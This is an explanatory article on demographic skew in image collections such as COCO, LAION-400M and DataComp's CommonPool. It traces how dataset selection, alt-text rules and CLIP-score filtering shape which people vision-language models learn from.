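# Demographic skew in image datasets and its transfer to vision-language models

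## What demographic skew is and which models learn from image collections

Demographic skew is a difference between how groups of people appear in a dataset and how they appear in a stated reference, such as a country's population or an equal split. A well-known case is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of captioned photographs that computer vision researchers have widely used to train and test their systems. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) paid crowdworkers to label the people in COCO. Of the images they could examine, 47.4% showed men and 21.0% showed women.

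Counts like these matter because software learns from the images. A model trained on pictures of twice as many men as women may caption, sort or draw people differently as a result. Researchers call it bias transfer when a model acquires a skew from its data, and bias amplification when its output is more skewed than the data. Nearly all of this work relies on perceived attributes, meaning that an observer or a classifier assigned the gender or skin tone without input from the person in the photograph.

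### Four things to count

"Bias" in an image collection can mean several different measurements.

- People share is the fraction of images that show at least one person. It is about 29% in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images and texts from the web, going by the detections that Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published.
- Group share is the fraction of the depicted people, or of the images with people, that belongs to one group. In LAION-400M about 42% of the detected people look male to the classifier and 35% look female.
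- Association is a group's appearing with an object, activity or word more or less often than its group share predicts. Men in LAION-400M turn up alongside crime words 57% more often than their share would suggest.
- Prominence is how much a person dominates the image. In COCO the average man fills 27% of the picture and the average woman 14%, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *REVISE*, who also found the women further from the centre.

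People share measures how much of a collection involves people at all, while the other measures concern which groups appear. It varies a lot within a single collection. Wang and colleagues found a person in 55% of the COCO images that contain cake and in 15% of those that contain broccoli.

Group share and association are the two kinds of skew that writers most often confuse. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) defines them separately. In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, 800 show men and 200 show women, and a tenth of each group is cooking. The group share is lopsided, but cooking is not associated with either gender. A second collection has 500 men and 500 women, with every woman in a kitchen and every man outdoors. The group shares are equal, but setting is completely associated with gender. Adding photographs of women would balance the first collection, but it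 would not weaken the association in the second unless the new photographs were taken outside kitchens.

Real collections have subtler versions of this. Wang and colleagues looked at pictures of organs (the musical instrument) in OpenImages, a large labelled collection of photographs from the site Flickr. Men and women appeared with organs about equally often, with no statistically significant difference, so a count alone would suggest the pictures were balanced. But when the researchers measured how far each person was from the instrument, allowing for the size of both in the frame, the men were closer. The men tended to be playing, while the women were often just in the same room.

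### Skewed compared with what?

These counts show skew only when compared with a reference. It is easy to overlook this step with COCO because about half of all people are female, which makes the reference obvious, but there is no such obvious reference for occupations.

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, asked five text-to-image generators (programs that draw a picture from a written prompt) for faces from 151 occupations, in English and in German. For technical and engineering jobs, the German prompts produced 34% women, 16 percentage points below an equal share. But four of the five generators drew the technical workforce as less male than it was in the German Federal Employment Agency's figures for 2024. The direction of the skew can therefore depend on whether the pictures are compared with equal shares or with the actual workforce.

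The comparison is rough because Klassert and colleagues could only approximately match their occupations to the agency's broader sectors. Their German prompts also included explicitly feminine job titles, which may have raised the women's share; the English prompts gave 26%. Still, any share between the workforce figure and one half would count as skewed in opposite directions, depending on which of the two is the reference.

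Recent studies measure skew against different references. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compared seven leading image generators with equal shares for gender, age and skin tone, and all seven deviated. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used United States Census data, and noted that this assumes the census distribution is the desired one. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used United Nations tables of the world's population. Those tables cover age and gender but not race, so the researchers constructed a racial reference themselves by assigning countries to racial groups by region, which put India in "Others" with Latin America.

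That study also used a second reference, the generator's own output when the prompt named no emotion. Comparing against it shows whether naming an emotion changes the mix of people in the images. A generator could show skew against the world's population but none against this second reference, if it produced the same mix of people whether the prompt asked for a happy face, an angry face or no particular emotion.

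The choice depends partly on a factual matter, how the model will be used. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that a test collection can be representative only of a stated target population, which they define as all the images a model might meet in its job. For a driving system, that population would include images of the pedestrians on the roads where the car will drive, so it would be wrong to match a world average.

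The rest is a value judgement, and it is hardest where the world itself is unequal. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets users pick the target for generated pictures. In their example for the prompt "doctor", the target is 5.8% Black doctors, based on statistics that a language model looked up. An equal split across the example's four groups would make it 25%. A textbook publisher might want either, and Nizam and Davis accept that people can reasonably disagree. *FairT2I* (2025) offers employment statistics as one possible target but warns that real-world distributions "are not inherently fair". Wang and colleagues describe the same tension for photographs, between showing the world as it is and showing it as we think it should be.

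Measurement cannot settle which reference to use, but a researcher can state the reference first and then report how far the dataset is from it. A reader who prefers another reference can then redo the calculation, which is not possible if the researcher says only that the dataset "is biased".

### Curated and web-scraped collections

COCO is a curated collection. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the makers of such collections typically choose a list of classes, usually decide how many images each class should have, gather pictures from search engines or with cameras, and have annotators label and sort them. COCO also has five human-written captions for every image. This labour keeps curated collections small. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that COCO and Visual Genome, another hand-labelled set, have roughly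 100,000 training photographs each.

A web-scraped collection needs no annotators, because its makers take images from web pages together with text that is already there. This is usually the alt text, which a page's author attaches to an image for search engines and for people who cannot see it. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 400 million such pairs, about 4,000 times the size of COCO. They looked for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

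OpenAI did not release the collection, so most outside work relies on open substitutes. The most common are LAION-400M and its successor LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Google's WebLI is larger, with 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts.

Curated and scraped collections both get most of their pictures from the internet. For a curated set, people looked at the pictures and wrote about them specifically for the dataset. A scraped set uses text from the web page where the picture appeared. That text may have been written to sell a shirt or report a trial, and it may not mention the person in the picture.

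### What the models learn from pictures and text

Three families of model learn from these pairs. They learn rather different things.

Matching models learn which text belongs with which image. The best known is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues trained on their 400 million pairs. It has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. The numbers act as coordinates, so every image and every text has a position in one shared space. Each training step uses 32,768 images with their texts, and adjusts both parts so that each image moves closer to its own text and away from the other texts in that step. The researchers first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption, but switched to matching whole texts because it took much less computing.

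CLIP learns to match pictures with texts without being given a definition of "sailor". It can use anything in a picture that helps to find the right text, such as a uniform, a deck or the sea. If most texts that mention sailors come with pictures of men, a male appearance helps too. This is the basic way an association in the data could become one in the model, even when training works as intended.

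Once a model is trained, a user can sort photographs by writing candidate labels and checking which one is closest to each image, or search a photo library by typing a description. Newer models use the same approach with some changes. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the model of that name on WebLI to classify every possible pairing of image and text separately as a match or not. They also filtered the training data to reduce skew in both group share and association.

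Text-to-image generators learn to produce pictures from words. Researchers have examined Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, more than any other. During training, the model learns to remove random noise that has been added to an image, using the caption as a guide. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or skin tone, but the picture has to show all three, so the model generates whatever its training made likely. Skew is easier to see in a generator than in a matching model, because anyone can generate a hundred pictures of doctors and count how often each group appears.

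Captioning and chat models learn to produce text about an image. Older captioners typically learned directly from a curated set; Zhao and colleagues trained six of them on COCO's photographs and captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the newer type as an image encoder, a language model and a link between the two. The encoder turns a picture into numbers and is very often the image half of a pretrained CLIP or SigLIP. "Vision-language model", or VLM, usually means any model that learned from images together with text and can match, describe or answer questions about them, so the term covers both CLIP and the chat models.

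Joining an image encoder to a language model takes relatively little data. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 vision-language models with the same two-stage recipe. They first trained only the link between the two parts, on about 558,000 image-text examples, then trained the link and the language model together on about 665,000 more. The image encoder stayed fixed in both stages. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) also starts from a ready-made CLIP encoder but modifies the encoder's training in the second stage.

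The encoder determines what visual information the language model receives, according to Yang and colleagues. It learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs from the web, well before the chat model was built, so the chat model could inherit a skew from a collection that its builders never used. Skew could also come from the language model, which was trained on a large amount of text without images, or from the later training examples. When a chat assistant mistakenly describes a woman in a white coat as a nurse, the mistake alone is not enough to identify which of these sources is responsible.

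### From selection to use

There are five steps between a photograph and a model's answer, and each can introduce skew or change existing skew.

The first stage is selection, when someone decides which scenes, search terms or websites to draw from. Filtering then removes some of the material, such as pairs with very short text or tiny images, and what is removed may differ from what remains. Annotation adds words and labels. Training produces a model from the pairs, and during use the model receives prompts and pictures that its makers did not choose. Two people using the same image generator can get pictures of quite different groups of people if one types "a nurse" and the other "a person at work".

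These steps don't always happen in this order. In a scraped collection, the annotation exists before selection starts, because the alt text was already on the page and the crawler searches by it. Trained models are also used to select new data. LAION-400M consists of image-text pairs that CLIP scored as matching well enough, so a model trained on one scraped collection helped determine what went into a later one.

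## How curated collections choose scenes, and why people fill them

More than half of COCO's training photographs show a person, although its makers had no rule requiring one. Their collection method, which they described in detail, probably explains why so many do.

### How COCO's makers found their photographs

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) built *Microsoft COCO* to teach software to recognise ordinary objects in ordinary surroundings. They took candidate objects from PASCAL VOC, an earlier and smaller dataset, and from a list of frequent words for visible things. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they could see, indoors and outdoors. They scored the resulting 272 candidates for how common, useful and varied they were. They kept a balance between groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture, and dropped categories for which 5,000 examples would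 be hard to find. The final list had 91 categories.

"Person" is one of the 91 categories, and many of the others are things that people hold, wear or ride. Ten are sports equipment: frisbee, skis, snowboard, sports ball, kite, baseball bat, baseball glove, skateboard, surfboard and tennis racket. Most photographs of a surfboard, for example, probably show someone using it. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were also on the list, but the team didn't outline them in the 2014 release because the photographs contained too many.

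The photographs came from Flickr, where amateur photographers upload pictures with keywords. Lin and colleagues chose it because it has fewer "iconic" images than an ordinary web search returns. An iconic image shows its subject as a catalogue would, for example a bicycle in profile, centred and unobstructed. They thought that existing software performed fairly well on such views and poorly on everything else.

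Using Flickr also limited whose lives could appear in COCO. Open Images, another collection of Flickr photographs, draws a disproportionate number of them from North America and Europe. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of Open Images' cultural bias to where Flickr's pictures come from and to its English category list. The same concern applies to COCO, which also used Flickr and an English list.

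A search for "dog" tends to return large, centred dogs. A search for "dog + car" returned many more cluttered pictures, which usually contained several other kinds of object. Lin and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of categories and for objects combined with 40 kinds of scene, including kitchens, classrooms, playgrounds and food courts. Only beach, river, valley, forest and mountain are natural landscapes. Nearly all the other scenes are places that people built or laid out for their own use.

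The team downloaded at most five photographs that one photographer had taken within a short time. This stops a single wedding or baseball game from supplying hundreds of pictures of the same people, but it has no effect on what photographers as a group like to photograph. If a thousand parents each upload five pictures of a child's football match, all 5,000 are within the limit.

Finally, paid crowdworkers removed invalid or iconic images from grids of 128 candidates. The main text mentions this filter only for rare categories that the team had to search for individually, but an appendix describes it for the paired searches too. Lin and colleagues found the choice of instructions crucial, and gave workers examples of both iconic and non-iconic images.

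### Why avoiding iconic pictures can bring in people

Scenes as well as objects can be iconic. An iconic scene is a place photographed from its standard viewpoint, like a kitchen in a property advertisement or a beach on a postcard. Lin and colleagues remark that such images "commonly lack people". Avoiding them therefore raises the share of images that contain people, even if no one is selecting for people.

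The effect could be large. Suppose a search returns 1,000 photographs, of which 300 are iconic scenes with a person in one in ten, and 700 are other pictures with a person in 55% of them. Before filtering, 415 of the 1,000 photographs show someone, a people share of 41.5%. If the workers remove all the iconic scenes, the people share becomes 55%. (These numbers are invented.)

Removing iconic objects can have the opposite effect. A studio portrait has one large, centred subject in a standard pose, so it fits the definition of iconic, and a worker who applied the instructions strictly would reject it. Lin and colleagues did not report the people share before and after filtering, so the net effect is unknown. The filter may have changed how people appear more than how often, by removing posed portraits and keeping pictures of people doing something.

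The paired searches probably mattered too. The 91 categories form 4,095 possible pairs, and only 90 include "person". If the team had searched for every pair equally often, about 2% of the searches would have named a person. Lin and colleagues don't say how many photographs each pair supplied, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the people in COCO are in photographs found by searching for other objects. Two unrelated objects are often in the same photograph because somebody is using them.

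### How many pictures contain a person

*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) counted 64,115 COCO training images with at least one labelled person. That is 54% of the 118,287 images that *Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images* (2022) reports for the 2017 training set. *CrowdHuman* doesn't name the COCO release it used, but its combined count of people and crowd regions is within seven of the later paper's person total for the 2017 training set, so the 64,115 images almost certainly come from that same set of photographs.

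Whether 54% is high depends on the comparison. Four other collections give very different figures:

- Girrbach and colleagues ran a person detector on CC12M, a web-scraped set of 12 million image-text pairs, and found people in about 4.2 million images, or 35%.
- VizWiz-Captions consists of photographs taken by blind people. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) reports that a detector found a person in 29% of them.
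- ImageNet is a large collection of pictures sorted by object category. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a face detector found someone in 3,096 of the 50,000 validation images, or 6%.
- CrowdHuman, the dataset that Shao and colleagues built themselves, has people in every image.

The ImageNet figure is too low, because a face detector misses people who are far away or have their backs turned. (*Automating Ambiguity* also gives a figure of 7.6%, which appears to be the number of people, rather than the number of images with people, divided by the size of the collection.) Even so, the gap between 6% and 54% is so wide that missed faces probably don't explain all of it. Lin and colleagues found that over 60% of images in ImageNet contain a single category of object, compared with 10% in COCO. This fits the idea that cluttered scenes are more likely to include people, but the two collections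 also have different lists of objects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clutter.

The share of VizWiz-Captions images that contain people is low, partly because its makers protected privacy by removing every image that showed someone's face. They suspect that many of the remaining people appear only as hands, legs or torsos, or are printed on a book cover or product box. A detector that counts printed faces as people will include images of packaging in that share.

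Even datasets of the same kind of scene can differ widely in how often people appear. Shao and colleagues looked at three datasets filmed from cars driving through streets. People appear in 18% of the images in Caltech, 26% in KITTI and 83% in CityPersons, whose makers drove through several cities. The share depends on which streets the car drives down and which frames the makers keep, so there is no natural share for a dataset of street scenes to match.

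COCO pictures that contain people have four on average, and 61% of them have at least two. When a picture contained a dense group, COCO's workers outlined 10 to 15 people and marked the rest as a single "crowd", which is why Shao and colleagues found no COCO image with 20 or more people. Counts of individual people in COCO are therefore too low for crowded scenes, but the share of pictures that contain people is unaffected.

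Even with that limit, people make up about 30% of the objects that workers outlined in the 2014 training and validation images (about 270,000 of 886,000), though they are one of 80 categories in that release.

Raw counts don't show what share of a dataset is people, so they can mislead when datasets differ in size. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports about 3.5 million labelled people, almost 14 times as many as COCO. But Open Images is generally about ten times larger than other datasets of its kind, so most of the difference may come from its size.

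### Collections that require a person

Other makers did write a rule for choosing images. Shao and colleagues built CrowdHuman to test whether software could pick out individuals who overlap in a crowd, which required a rule that selected crowded scenes. They ran about 150 searches such as "friends at a party" and "students playing basketball", took up to 500 images from each, and discarded pictures with few people or little overlap between them. About 25,000 of 60,000 candidates remained, and the training and validation images average 22.6 people each.

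The High-Level (HL) dataset required a person in each image for a different reason. Most COCO captions list what is visible, and Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023), in *HL Dataset*, wanted descriptions that also drew on the annotator's interpretation of the scene. They showed crowdworkers COCO photographs and asked where the picture was taken, what the subject was doing and why. The last two questions make little sense without a person in the picture, so they randomly chose 14,997 photographs that COCO's labels showed to contain at least one. Three workers answered each question for each picture, producing 134,973 captions.

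Cafagna and colleagues conclude that sports activities are "predominant" in the result, though they rely on lists of frequent words and don't give a percentage. The most frequent verbs in the answers about actions include "play", "ski", "surf" and "skateboard", and the most frequent settings include baseball, tennis and skiing.

Much of this sport was already in COCO. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected questions and answers about more than 200,000 COCO photographs, with and without people. Apart from "yes", "no", numbers and colours, the two most common answers were "tennis" and "baseball". The person rule probably increased the share of sport, because it removed photographs of zebras, trains and plates of food with no people in them, while most pictures of tennis include a player. Cafagna and colleagues did not compare the share of sport before and after applying the rule,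 so the size of any increase is unknown.

The rule also worked imperfectly. One HL picture shows a motorcycle in a garage, and a worker asked what the subject was doing wrote that "the bike is just standing alone". Another shows two cats that appear to be watching television. The researchers selected pictures by label without checking each one, so a picture could have qualified because of a labelled person who was tiny or mostly hidden. Some of the labels may also have been wrong.

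For the More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP) project at Google, Schumann and colleagues sampled 100,000 photographs from Open Images, using only those that already had at least one of the labels "person", "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". They wanted a box drawn around every visible person, with labels for perceived gender presentation and age range, so that researchers could test whether software worked equally well for different groups.

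MIAP therefore depended on Open Images' earlier labels. In Open Images, a classifier proposes labels for each picture, and human annotators confirm or reject them. If the classifier never proposed a person label for a photograph of people, MIAP could not include it. If the classifier missed some groups more often than others, MIAP would underrepresent them. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their selection "may have propagated/amplified any biases" in the earlier labelling.

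The relabelling shows that the earlier annotators had missed people unevenly. For most of Open Images, they had drawn boxes only for the most specific labels. If a picture of a woman and several men in suits had the labels "person" and "woman" but not "man", they would box the woman and leave out the men. They boxed the bride but not the groom in one wedding photograph, and the only person they left out of a military photograph was a woman in uniform.

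When the MIAP annotators drew boxes around everyone, they labelled additional people in about 30% of the pictures. The number of people labelled predominantly feminine rose by 32%, from 76,283 to 100,672, and the number labelled predominantly masculine rose by 21%, from 143,320 to 174,047. This reduced the ratio of masculine to feminine labels from 1.9 to 1.7, but more complete labelling can't change who appears in the photographs.

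### Needed rules and unplanned effects

The person rules of CrowdHuman, HL and MIAP follow from their purposes, although a different way of finding people would have served MIAP's purpose as well or better. COCO's high share of people, 54%, was a side effect of how Lin and colleagues looked for cluttered scenes, and their purpose didn't require it. They wanted objects in cluttered, natural settings, and a collection with many more untidy kitchens without people would still have taught software to find ovens.

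This difference matters when someone wants to change a collection. Without its person rule, two of HL's three questions would stop working. COCO could have lowered its share of images with people by adding searches for unoccupied places, with little effect on its goal. In either kind of collection, that share is not evidence of how often people appear in the world, or even on Flickr.

A selection rule needed for one task can also carry over to another that doesn't need it. In an earlier study, *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2022) used 14,997 COCO images to teach a captioning model to name the type of place in a picture. For this task, they asked annotators only "Where is the picture taken?" An empty restaurant would have been a suitable example, but every photograph had to have a person label. A model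 trained this way gets almost no practice at naming places with nobody in them. They did not test whether this made the model worse at describing empty scenes.

Requiring photographs to include people does not control which people appear. Cafagna and colleagues chose at random among COCO photographs with people, so their collection should have roughly the same mix of groups as those photographs, including the surplus of men. They say that any biases in COCO will also be present in their collection.

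### Scenes built from clip art

An abstract scene is a picture that somebody composes from a fixed set of clip art, while the software records exactly which pieces are used and where. Such scenes appealed to researchers in the early 2010s, when programs were still poor at recognising objects in photographs, because they allowed researchers to study what a picture means without first having to solve recognition.

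For *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction*, Zitnick and Parikh (2013) had an artist draw one boy and one girl, each with seven poses and five facial expressions, along with 56 other pieces, including trees, toys, hats and animals. The researchers chose children playing outside because play involves a wide range of actions and objects, and because children often act out adult situations.

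Crowdworkers in the United States then composed the scenes by dragging pieces onto a background of grass and sky. Each worker received five versions of the boy, five of the girl and 18 other pieces, and had to make a realistic illustration for a children's story book. A scene needed at least six pieces and could contain at most one boy and one girl. Workers could flip each piece and choose from three sizes.

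These rules set a maximum number of children but no minimum, so a worker could have made a picture of a bear among trees. Yet 97.6% of the scenes contain at least one child, while trees appear in 50.3% and bears in 11.1%. The instructions probably encouraged this, since most story books have characters, and ten of the 28 available pieces were children. As in COCO, people appear in a very high share of the images even though no rule required them.

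The kit alone determined some kinds of skew. It contained no adults and only two children, so workers could not make the people more varied in age or race. But workers could still create associations. Zitnick and Parikh mention that balloons almost always appear with the girl, although the rules didn't connect the two and every worker could also use the boy.

The association between the girl and the balloons may reflect a fairly small number of original choices, because the scenes are not independent of one another. Workers first made 1,002 scenes, and other people described each one in a sentence or two. The researchers then collected ten new scenes to match each description, 10,020 in total. If one description had the girl holding balloons, up to ten scenes could repeat the combination. The interface also always included the pieces from the original scene, even those the description left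 out. Zitnick, Vedantam and Parikh (2015), in *Adopting Abstract Images for Semantic Scene Understanding*, later used the same kit and scenes to study which objects people notice and remember.

Agrawal and colleagues built a larger and more varied collection for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures. It included the COCO photographs and 50,000 new abstract scenes. Workers could make indoor as well as outdoor scenes from a kit of 20 "paperdoll" people "spanning genders, races, and ages", more than 100 objects and 31 animals.

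Workers composed each scene by dragging clip art from folders beside the picture, and they could flip and resize each piece. A piece's size also determined whether it appeared in front of other pieces or behind them. Each doll had eight facial expressions, and workers could bend its limbs by moving small green circles.

The makers of a kit like this choose which dolls are available, and its users choose which ones appear, how often, with which objects and how prominently. Even a kit with equal numbers of male and female dolls could therefore produce scenes that pair the two with different objects or show one more prominently than the other. Adding more dolls would allow more variety, but users might not use them.

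It isn't known whether any of this happened. Agrawal and colleagues report that 150,000 questions and 1.95 million answers were collected for the 50,000 scenes, but there seem to be no published figures for how often workers chose each doll, what share of the scenes include people, or how those people divide by gender, race or age. Counting them should be much easier than counting people in photographs, because a researcher could read the identity, position and size of every doll from the record of the scene. The groups would still depend on how the artist had drawn each doll, but nobody would have to guess them from a blurred face in the background.

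### What happens when datasets share photographs

Collecting photographs is expensive, so researchers often write new annotations for old ones. VQA's 204,721 real photographs come from COCO. Visual Genome uses photographs that appear in both COCO and YFCC100M, a larger Flickr collection. GQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, uses Visual Genome's images. OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, uses COCO images directly.

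All of these datasets inherit the choices that Lin and colleagues made in 2014, including the list of 91 categories, the use of Flickr and the preference for cluttered scenes. Researchers building on COCO can change what a model learns about a photograph by adding new questions or captions, and they can select a different subset of photographs, as Cafagna and colleagues did, but they can't use photographs that COCO's searches never found.

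The overlap also makes a repeated finding weaker evidence. Finding more men than women in COCO, VQA and OK-VQA is close to a single observation of one set of photographs, because the three collections share their source. The overlap affects model testing too. The captioning model in Cafagna and colleagues' 2022 study had already been trained on COCO's photographs when the researchers gave it new descriptions of them. A model that does well on several of these datasets may still do poorly on pictures chosen in another way.

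## How web crawling and filtering decide which people are kept

Web-scraped datasets are drawn from pictures already online, so any skew in those pictures is present before filtering begins. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues measured gender skew in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). They took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a standard database of English. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each word and kept the top 100 pictures, 349,500 in all. Three crowdworkers labelled the gender of each face, and the researchers used the majority label.

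The researchers placed each word on a scale from −1 (every face female) to 1 (every face male). The average over the 2,986 words in their main comparison was 0.14, or about 57 male faces in every 100. For the 685 occupations they could match to official US figures for 2019, the average was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures, so the share of men was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the pictures.

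The researchers also found a weaker male skew in news text, at 0.03, but that comparison is less direct. The text score reflects how often a word occurs near words for men or women, and they had to rescale it to match the image score. They report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result.

A follow-up study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all of these sites, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Observers' impressions can't explain all of this, because among celebrities whose real ages are public, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

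Most of these pictures come from search results or from sites about famous people. A crawler collects whatever is on the pages it visits, including online shops and personal blogs, so the mix of people in a crawled dataset could differ from these figures.

### From a web page to LAION-400M

*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the rules used to build LAION-400M, and lists them in order, so readers can consider whom each rule could remove. The team started with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's copy of billions of public web pages, and used pages from 2014 to 2021. This excluded people whose photographs exist only in private accounts, messages or paper albums.

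The team then looked for images with alt text, which excludes anyone who appears only in images without it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text.

The team next dropped pairs with alt text shorter than five characters. This rule would remove a family snapshot labelled "Mum" but keep a press photograph labelled with an actor's full name. It would also remove most images labelled only with a full name in Chinese characters, since these names are usually two or three characters long. The team also dropped image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, which could remove pictures of people from sites that use very small images for slow connections, but Schuhmann gives no breakdown of what either rule removed.

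De-duplication removed an image-text pair only if both its web address and its text matched an earlier pair, so it rarely removed a person entirely. Its main weakness was that it missed copies at different addresses, so a photograph on 50 websites could stay in the collection 50 times. Celebrities and stock-photo models were probably repeated most often. The team also skipped addresses that had previously failed to respond in time, which made people whose photographs were on slow or unreliable websites more likely to be left out.

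Schuhmann describes the resulting dataset as English image-text pairs but doesn't list a language filter among the steps. *T-MARS* (2023), a later paper on filtering, reports that the dataset's makers removed captions in other languages. Such a rule excludes people pictured on pages written for local readers in most of the world, regardless of what the image shows.

The team next used CLIP to score how well each text fitted its image, and removed every pair that scored below 0.3. The last rules were meant to exclude illegal sexual images. They removed any picture that CLIP flagged as possibly sexual if its text or content seemed related to children or teenagers. Schuhmann says that these rules also removed many harmless pictures, which the team accepted because the supply of new ones was so large. The rules therefore probably removed some harmless pictures of young people.

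The collection also changes after release. For copyright reasons, LAION published a list of web addresses, and each user has to download the pictures from them. A photograph disappears from later copies if its owner deletes it, the business that posted it closes or the website moves. Two models trained on LAION-400M in different years may therefore have learned from somewhat different sets of people. Schuhmann does not report how many links stop working or who appeared in the missing pictures.

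### When one model chooses the next model's data

Filtering by CLIP score probably matters more than the other rules because it removes so many pairs. For the larger LAION-5B, it cut about 50 billion image-text pairs to 5.85 billion, based on figures from Hong and colleagues' paper and LAION's own total.

The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors CLIP produces for the image and the text. It rises as the vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose a cut-off of 0.3 after people had looked at examples. Schuhmann adds that 0.28 or 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases, so the team knew the cut-off would discard some good matches.

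Errors in the model used for filtering can carry over to the model trained on the filtered data. If CLIP learned from data in which most surgeons were men, it may place a photograph of a woman operating slightly further from the word "surgeon" than a similar photograph of a man. Even though both captions are correct, the pair showing the woman would then get a lower score and be more likely to fall below the cut-off.

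In a hypothetical crawl, 700 pictures captioned "surgeon" show men and 300 show women. If a filter keeps 35% of the pictures of men and 28% of those of women, 245 and 84 remain, and the women's share falls from 30% to about 26%. If someone trains a new model on the remaining pictures and uses it to filter another crawl, the gap in pass rates could widen.

LAION's team inspected 3,456 image-text pairs from the finished collection and found only three bad captions. To find correct captions that the filter had wrongly rejected, they would have had to inspect the discarded pairs.

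### What the filter removed from DataComp

Hong and colleagues compared CommonPool before and after filtering. CommonPool is a web crawl released for DataComp, a competition to build better training sets. From a version with 12.8 million image-text pairs, they kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's creators had done, and calculated what percentage of each group's pairs remained.

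For gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Filtering reduced the women's share of these pictures from about 41% to about 38%. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men. A second way of assigning gender gave similar pass rates, 28% for men and 25% for women.

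Among the youngest faces, female faces were more common than male faces and more likely to pass the filter. The advantage in passing reversed above about age 20, and women in their sixties passed less often than men of the same age. The filter therefore strengthened the skew towards younger women that Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found in online images generally.

The filter removed faces labelled Asian most often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces. White faces were the majority before and after filtering, so the filter did not simply remove smaller groups more often. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women.

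These race labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. Hong and colleagues assigned them by finding the most similar faces in a database of 597 people who had stated their own race, using CLIP embeddings to measure similarity. If CLIP represents certain faces poorly, that could affect both the label and the filter score.

Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed filtering 61% of the time, compared with 30% overall, partly because they are in English. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity words.

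Captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" also passed the filter more often when they mentioned men, while captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. These gaps are consistent with CLIP giving higher scores to stereotypical pairs. But the researchers picked the words with the largest gaps from a longer list, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

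Pass rates also varied by type of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest, 20 percentage points above the next type. Their captions are usually literal descriptions written to help customers find a picture, and the filter favors captions that closely match their images. As a result, people who pose for stock photographs probably make up a larger share of the filtered collection than of the crawl.

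Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's gender or race caused a rejection. One group's pictures may come more often from sites with good alt text, so even an unbiased filter would pass more of them. This limits what the audit shows about CLIP, but the filtered collection has the same mix of people whatever the cause. The audit also covers only one round of filtering, so it can't show whether the skew grows when a model trained on filtered data is used as the next filter.

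### English captions and missing places

In CommonPool, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed the CLIP filter. These figures imply that English makes up roughly 57% of what remains and that captions in other languages passed only about 20% of the time. CLIP was trained on English text, so it filters by language even when nobody intends it to. Filtering also removed a larger share of the images from non-Western websites. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western sites shrank and sometimes disappeared, which suggests that language accounts for much of it.

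Many developers also filter by language on purpose. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this by training otherwise identical models on three versions of Google's WebLI dataset. The first had only images with English captions, the second had images with captions in any language, and the third had the same images as the second, with every caption translated into English. The first and third versions both have English text, so comparing them shows the effect of losing the images whose captions weren't in English.

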